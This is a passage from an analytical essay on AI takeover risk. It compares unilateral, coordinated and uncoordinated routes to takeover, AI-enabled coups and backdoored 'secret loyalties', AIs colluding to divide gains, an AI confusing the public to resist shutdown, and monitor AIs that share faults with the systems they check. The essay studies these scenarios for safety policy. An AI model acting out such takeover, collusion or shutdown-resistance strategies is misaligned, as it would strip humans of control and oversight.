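Which side is right depends on whether the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. If not, resilience is clearly safer, because it requires no attacks. If so, a well-protected project takes away its rivals' last chance to stop it, so they may strike while it is still being built. The case for *Plan A* is stronger than the case for sabotage alone, because an agreement can define violations and let inspectors look for them.

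### When the AI is stronger than the state

A state that uses AI as a weapon may not be able to control it. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. The state may therefore have an advantage over its rivals while its AI has an advantage over the state. Katzke and Futerman base much of their case against racing on this possibility. Bauschard asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes countries strong.

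The share-of-strength model can represent both comparisons. Suppose two states each have a strength of 1 without AI. In one case, the first state has an AI with a strength of 10 and the second has none. In the other, each has an AI with a strength of 4, and the second state's AI is obedient.

| Contest | Only the first state has AI (10) | Both states have AI (4 each) |
|---|---|---|
| First state and its obedient AI against the second state | 92% | 50% |
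| First state's AI against the first state | 91% | 80% |
| First state's AI against everyone else together | 83% | 40% |

The first column is the situation that supporters of racing hope for. The state has a 92% chance of beating its rival, but it would lose to its own AI almost as reliably. In the second column, the state has no advantage over its rival, and its own AI would still probably defeat it. A balance of power between states does not protect either of them from its own AI. The balance might help if the rival were willing to send its AI to rescue its enemy, and if that AI did not also rebel or make a deal with the first state's AI.

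A nuclear arsenal also protects a state much better against its rivals than against its own AI, which may be running in data centres at home.

An AI that gives a state an advantage over a foreign army does not always have an advantage over the state itself. The atomic bomb could destroy any city in the world, but it could not take control of the project that built it. If superintelligence helped a country mainly by designing better sensors or missiles, which soldiers then operated, the country could gain much of the military benefit without giving the AI much power of its own. The people who built the AI would also have access to its hardware and could watch it closely. The case that the AI would have an advantage over its owners is strong if it plans and fights the war itself, and weaker if it only supplies designs. Competition pushes countries towards letting the AI plan and fight, since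 a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't.

The speed of the race makes control harder. A decisive military advantage requires AI's abilities to increase very quickly, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this is also when losing control is most likely. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, and that the AI could do some of this research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. They also point out that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a country that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them.

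All this reduces the value of winning alone. Suppose that it falls from 4 to 2 in the game between two countries, that a race between both is worth 1, and that the other numbers stay the same. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then better on average when:

3*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

This is true whenever *q* is above 50%. Each country then prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so, and races only out of fear. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and conclude that countries should agree on ways to check what each is building. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks optimistic in late 2026, because the companies that sell AI to the public are also training the most capable models.

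In a September paper on American strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND treats the two comparisons as separate uncertainties. One is whether a single actor can gain a decisive lead over its competitors, and the other is whether humans and advanced AI can reach a stable balance. The remaining uncertainties are how close the danger is, whether countries can cooperate to hold back, and whether one country can suppress another's AI programme. A unilateral strategy may make sense if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States can keep it, but the case for restraint becomes stronger if humans and AI cannot coexist.

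These answers can conflict. If a decisive advantage is possible but coexistence is not, the winner of the race will have built an AI that defeats everyone, including the winner. RAND does not claim to know which answers are right. It recommends a strategy of "freedom of action", in which the United States keeps its options open by spending money now on measures such as safety research, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy is closer to another strategy on RAND's list, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. Keeping options open is sensible while the uncertainties last, but some options expire once an AI is built, including an agreement not to build it.

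### The holder against its own citizens

Even if a state could control its AI, a particular person or group would give the orders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the risk of a "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" separately from that of an AI takeover. In a human takeover, the opposition may be the holder's fellow citizens and the country's courts, legislature and army.

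Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed many helpers, who can refuse or talk. AI could replace most of them, which would make a plot easier to keep secret. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs a thousand people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one that needs twenty has about a 90% chance.

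Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve everyone, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, gaining power until they no longer needed anyone's consent.

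An AI that always obeys its commander makes the problem worse, because it would fire on a crowd when a human soldier might refuse. Developers could protect citizens from a coup by training AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. But they would then have to trust the AI to judge which orders are illegal, and a state that fears losing control of its AI may be reluctant to give it any grounds to disobey.

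The holder could also be a company. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private AI laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach, and that they hold most of the knowledge about what the best models can do. A government can still send police to a company's offices or cut off its electricity. That becomes harder if the government's own defences run on the company's models, or if officials don't know what the company has built.

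A coup requires much less than world domination, because the plotters don't have to defeat foreign countries and their nuclear weapons first. But it could be a step towards domination. Christiano's small laboratory would have to become thousands of times as productive to outcompete the world, whereas a group that captured the US government would immediately control the resources of a state whose economy produces about a quarter of world output. If that state already had a decisive advantage over its rivals, the group would gain that advantage too.

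Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as three successive barriers that a country must get past to win the race. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all. They add that a race encourages speed and secrecy, which make it harder for the public to notice what its leaders are doing. But a leader who wanted more power at home would not regard the concentration of power as a danger, and might race even when racing was against the country's interests.

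## How does the choice of comparison change risk estimates and safety policy?

A single estimate of AI takeover risk combines scenarios in which the AIs face different opponents. In a unilateral takeover, one AI has to beat everyone, including the other AIs. In a coordinated takeover, the AIs have to beat only humans and any AIs that stay loyal to humans. In an uncoordinated loss of control, which here includes companies and governments gradually ceasing to need people, no AI has to be stronger than the rest. The three probabilities add up to the total if a forecaster counts each takeover once, under the route by which it happens.

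### An example with invented numbers

The table compares a world where one developer is far ahead with a world where many developers have AIs of similar strength. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | One dominant developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral takeover | 10% | 2% |
| Coordinated takeover | 2% | 5% |
| Uncoordinated loss of control | 3% | 8% |
| Total | 15% | 15% |

In this example, spreading power leaves the total risk unchanged. The risk of unilateral takeover falls by four-fifths, or 8 percentage points, but the combined risk of coordinated takeover and uncoordinated loss of control rises by the same amount. Someone who counted only unilateral takeovers would therefore wrongly conclude that spreading power had removed four-fifths of the danger. Spreading power makes people safer here only if the other two risks together stay below 13%.

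These risks would probably grow somewhat, because more developers means more AIs that are powerful enough to matter, and stiffer competition leaves each developer less time for testing. By how much is unknown, and the increase might be small if methods for making AIs trustworthy are good enough.

The split also affects which precautions reduce risk most. With one dominant developer, halving the risk of unilateral takeover, perhaps by watching the leading developer's AI more closely, would cut the total risk to 10%, while halving both of the other risks would cut it to 12.5%. With many developers, the same changes would cut the total to 14% and 8.5% respectively.

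### What published estimates count

Matthew Barnett once put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at perhaps 10% over the next 50 years. He was discussing a violent takeover by one AI or a unified set of AIs, so his figure seems to cover unilateral and coordinated takeovers but not uncoordinated loss of control. He also sets aside anything that happens after humans have handed over control. In the invented world with many developers, the two takeover risks add up to 7%, less than half of the total risk. Someone could therefore accept his estimate and still put the chance that humans lose control well above 10%.

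One of his readers asked whether he meant 50 calendar years or 50 subjective years. If AIs thought and worked 50 times as fast as people, they could fit 50 subjective years into one calendar year.

Paul Christiano's recent warnings are far more alarming. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The article describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In November he told a Toronto audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He thinks the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He hopes the true figure is lower because governments may slow development.

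Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year alone looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers pressed ahead without taking precautions that slowed them down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He was giving an order of magnitude, although headlines have reported it as "about 10%". He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, then on his figures superintelligence would lead to a takeover well over 30% of the time.

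Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with him or Donald Trump as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This definition covers all three routes because it compares the AIs' power with people's, regardless of whether the AIs could beat one another. He explains the short-term risk by saying that AI research is becoming automated and could speed up sharply. Such a speed-up resembles the fast takeoff in which a unilateral takeover is most likely, whereas his 2019 account of failure emphasised AIs that turn on people without coordinating. Wells and Patel quote his figures as totals, without dividing them between routes.

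Barnett's 10%, spread evenly over 50 years, is about 0.2% a year. Christiano's figure for the next year is almost fifty times as high. The difference in what they count could explain this gap only if about 98% of Christiano's risk came from events that Barnett leaves out. Much more likely, they disagree about how soon AIs will far surpass humans. Barnett also made his estimate before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

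Summaries of such estimates can also change their meaning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if development goes ahead at full speed, but omits the three-year limit. According to the subheading of Wells's article, Christiano says AI will probably kill most of us. In the lecture, he said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, and that a takeover was only an even chance under the fastest development.

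Other forecasts concern only one step on the way to a takeover. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gave about 20%. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people once AIs far exceeded them in numbers and thinking power, and about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. These questions are about AIs compared with humans, and neither forecast addresses whether one AI would be ahead of the others.

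### Are people safer with many powerful AIs?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values, and one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive instead, about 10% of them would be aligned. Humans might then keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

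This argument relies on the law of large numbers, which applies only if the AIs' values are at least partly independent. If they all shared the same flaws from similar training, many AIs would carry the same risk as one.

Independence may not be enough either. Suppose there are 100 AIs, 10 of them aligned, and that each AI has a strength of 1, as does humanity as a whole. If the 90 misaligned AIs unite, they face a coalition of humanity and the aligned AIs with a strength of 11. In the share-of-strength model, the coalition wins only 11% of the time, hardly better than the 10% chance with a single AI. If 80 of the misaligned AIs stay out of the fight, the coalition wins 52% of the time. So most of the benefit of having many AIs comes from division among the misaligned ones.

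Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AIs to one. They acknowledge that many AIs might fight long, wasteful wars in which humanity was a civilian casualty, and say that if such wars were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI might be safer.

They also offer a model of when a single AI would prevail. The front-runner needs some time to prepare an attack. The next AI starts later and needs some time to prepare a defence. The front-runner wins if:

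Attack time < lag + defence time

If the second AI is 30 days behind and needs 10 days to protect itself, it survives only if the attack takes more than 40 days to prepare. In one of the paper's examples, the front-runner has a 0.3% chance of ending up alone when the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and the same defence time, it is almost certain to end up alone.

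The length of the takeoff drops out of the formula because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. This can be reconciled with Bostrom's view that the speed of the takeoff matters a great deal, since a front-runner that had become far more capable in a fast takeoff would probably also need less time to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it fairly likely that a defence takes longer than an attack, and that the lag alone is longer than an attack. Either is enough for the front-runner to win, so the outcome they consider safer may also be the less likely one. Part of their reasoning comes from computer security. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker has found. A defender with enough resources to fix 95 of the 100 flaws would stop that attacker 95%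 of the time, but an attacker who found ten flaws would still get in 42% of the time. Investment therefore improves defence, but a good defence may need a lot of it.

This model does not represent humans separately. If the second AI survives, we know only that it has protected itself. It might have done nothing to protect people, and the two AIs might then divide the world between them. The model is useful for estimating the risk of unilateral takeover, but a low estimate would not show that humanity was safe.

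### A world that prepares its defences first

The engineer Eric Drexler has a different reason for thinking that humanity could live alongside dangerous AIs. In 2019 he argued that a well-prepared world could contain unaligned superintelligent agents without being taken over by them. People would first develop AI services, which each do a limited task, such as designing a chip or testing a program. Together, these services could reach superintelligent ability, including in AI research, without anyone building a single agent with its own long-term aims. If people used them to secure the world's computers, factories and weapons, an unaligned agent that appeared later would face defences as capable as it was.

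In Drexler's argument, the opposition is humanity with AI that obeys it. The order of events is crucial because, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the defence is ready before the attacker exists and has no lag to make up. The argument holds only if the world is "well-prepared", and Drexler does not predict that it will be.

He returned to the argument four years later, after the arrival of large language models. He thought the AI services picture had held up well, because people adapt one general model to many limited tasks. But language models had also made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he now thought people would probably build them. He warned that a model able to imitate all kinds of people could just as readily imitate a malicious AI.

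Some of his readers doubted that services could defend anyone against agents. In a war, the side that decides faster has an advantage, and a single agent that sees the whole battlefield might decide faster than a collection of services with people in between. One reader therefore wanted aligned "guardian" agents. Another replied that a weapon that keeps modifying itself would never pass a military acceptance test, because the system in use would no longer be the one that had passed. That would be a good safeguard in peacetime, but it would weaken if a country believed its rival had already automated slightly more of its forces, since each would then have a reason to automate more than the other.

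### Buterin and Kokotajlo on defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case for defence in a July 2025 reply to the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario's worse ending, Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese AIs, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that biological attack, hacking and superhuman persuasion were each far from certain to succeed in a world that also had much better medicine, software and tools for checking information.

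One condition of his argument is that local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security and are not all controlled by Consensus-1. He thought this might or might not hold, because some countries' police forces are highly centralised and others are not.

Kokotajlo agreed that such measures might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. Even with a power grid and a computer network that a superintelligence could not hack, France would still have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

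Buterin and Kokotajlo are partly answering different questions. Buterin argues persuasively that better defences make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. In a long war, industrial strength matters more, and Kokotajlo is right that France would lose to the United States and China combined. But his answer assumes that Consensus-1 already controls both countries' industry. The underlying dispute is whether one AI, or one alliance of AIs, would gain that control.

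One commenter expected the US government to buy military AI from several companies, so that different units might run on different systems. Kokotajlo accepted that the United States could arm itself in a way that was safe even if all of its leading company's AIs were misaligned. He thought it would not, because doing so would slow the country down in its race with China, officials in the scenario already believed that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs would be superhuman at politics and would lobby against it.

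The commenter who expected the government to use several suppliers thought the deeper problem was that AIs with entirely separate histories might all turn out misaligned and agree to divide what they gained. Another commenter objected that the AIs might just as well make a deal with humans. One misaligned AI that did so could expose all the others, and humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, which an AI that plans to break the law cannot do.

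The first commenter still thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make such an offer, even if a large enough offer would prevent a takeover. A few people could promise an AI money but could not give it lasting legal rights or a real share of power without a government's help. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Deals are worth preparing, but they work best with AIs that would be content with a modest payment and least well with those that want most of the universe.

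### Who checks the checkers?

All these defences need AIs nearly as capable as the attacker, and Carlsmith warns that people who rely on such AIs are vulnerable to them too.

How much a checker helps depends on what it can do. Suppose that a main AI and its checker each have a 20% chance of being misaligned (these numbers are again invented). A checker with narrow powers can shut down the main AI but cannot take over the world. A checker with broad powers can do both, and the main AI cannot stop it. The table shows the chance that people lose control, assuming that every misaligned AI that can take over does so and that an aligned checker always stops a misaligned main AI.

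| Arrangement | Faults are independent | Both AIs share the same faults |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20% | 20% |
| Checker with narrow powers | 4% | 20% |
| Checker with broad powers | 20% | 20% |

A checker with narrow powers cuts the risk to a fifth if its faults are independent of the main AI's, because people then lose control only if both AIs are misaligned. A checker with broad powers does not reduce the risk. If aligned, it stops a misaligned main AI, but if misaligned, it takes over even when the main AI is loyal. Neither kind of checker helps if both AIs have the same faults.

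This favours checkers that differ as much as possible from the AI they watch and that can do little except raise an alarm or cut the power. But a weak checker may not understand what a superintelligence is doing, and one that has to fight it over hacked networks or with armed drones needs dangerous abilities of its own. Carlsmith notes that earlier generations of AI at the same company would probably do much of the checking. People would have had longer to study these older systems, but they might share their successor's faults.

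### Where policies conflict

Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. Someone who worries mainly about one AI beating all the others will tend to favour option control through rivals that hold the leader back, which means limiting leads and giving more developers access to the best models and computers. Someone more worried about AIs overpowering humans will want every powerful system to be trustworthy and people to keep enough leverage to manage without AI if they have to.

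The table sets out the likely effects of some of these measures. They are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| Measure | Unilateral takeover | Coordinated takeover | Uncoordinated loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give more developers access to the best models | Less likely | More likely if the models share faults | More likely |
| Protect models from theft | More likely if the leader's lead grows | Less likely | Less likely |
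| Buy military AI from several companies | Less likely | Less likely if their faults differ | Uncertain |
| Keep people able to run essential services without AI | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Improve defences against disease and hacking | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

The conflict is sharpest over theft. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the developers later wanted to slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their work and race ahead. He thinks better security would take at least several months, possibly six to twelve, and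 admits that few people share his view.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, however, theft shortens the lag between the leader and the next AI, which makes it harder for the leader to prevail alone. By that measure, a leak could make the world safer. But Christiano has the better argument, because a stolen AI has the same faults as the original. The theft gives the leader's owner a new competitor and takes away the option of slowing down, without giving humanity an independent ally. Anyone who wants several AIs to balance one another should want them to be developed separately, although that is slower and more expensive than copying.

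A pause can also concentrate power. Barnett doubts that "vast centralized regulatory controls over the entire world" would help if the fear is that one agent will dominate it. One reader replied that a decentralised world might turn out just as badly, and that some kind of singleton might be one of the best ways to prevent this. How much power a pause concentrates depends partly on what the regulator controls. An agency that can inspect data centres has much less power than one that also runs the most capable AI.

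Preserving human leverage conflicts less with the other aims, but it costs money. A power company that keeps engineers who can run the grid by hand has higher costs than one that doesn't. An army that can fight without its AI must train to fight both with and without it. Competition between companies and countries discourages both precautions, even though they would help whether the danger came from one AI or many.

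People also need to agree on when to use their leverage. Christiano warned in another of his Toronto lectures that an AI could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could confuse the public about whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). An off switch is of little use if much of the public believes that using it would be a coup. Governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and what evidence they must publish.

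### Which opponent do developers' thresholds assume?

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would call for stronger precautions. A model could reach the thresholds in the 2025 versions without being able to beat rival AI systems. One Google DeepMind threshold covered a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The relevant comparison there is between the model and the people who oversee it, including the tools they use.

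OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked a model's ability to improve AI. One sign that a model had reached the highest level was that a full generation of progress took a fifth as long as it would have in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Because this threshold compares the speed of research only with its past speed, it could warn of a fast takeoff, but it would not show whether other developers were speeding up equally or whether people could still control the result.

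Both thresholds are sensible for a company deciding what to do with its own model, but they are less suited to a danger that builds up across companies. Ten developers could each correctly find that their model was unable to escape human control by itself, while the ten models together ran so much of the economy and its defences that people could not recover if several failed at once. To detect this, someone would have to test the models together and check which safeguards against each model depend on the other models.
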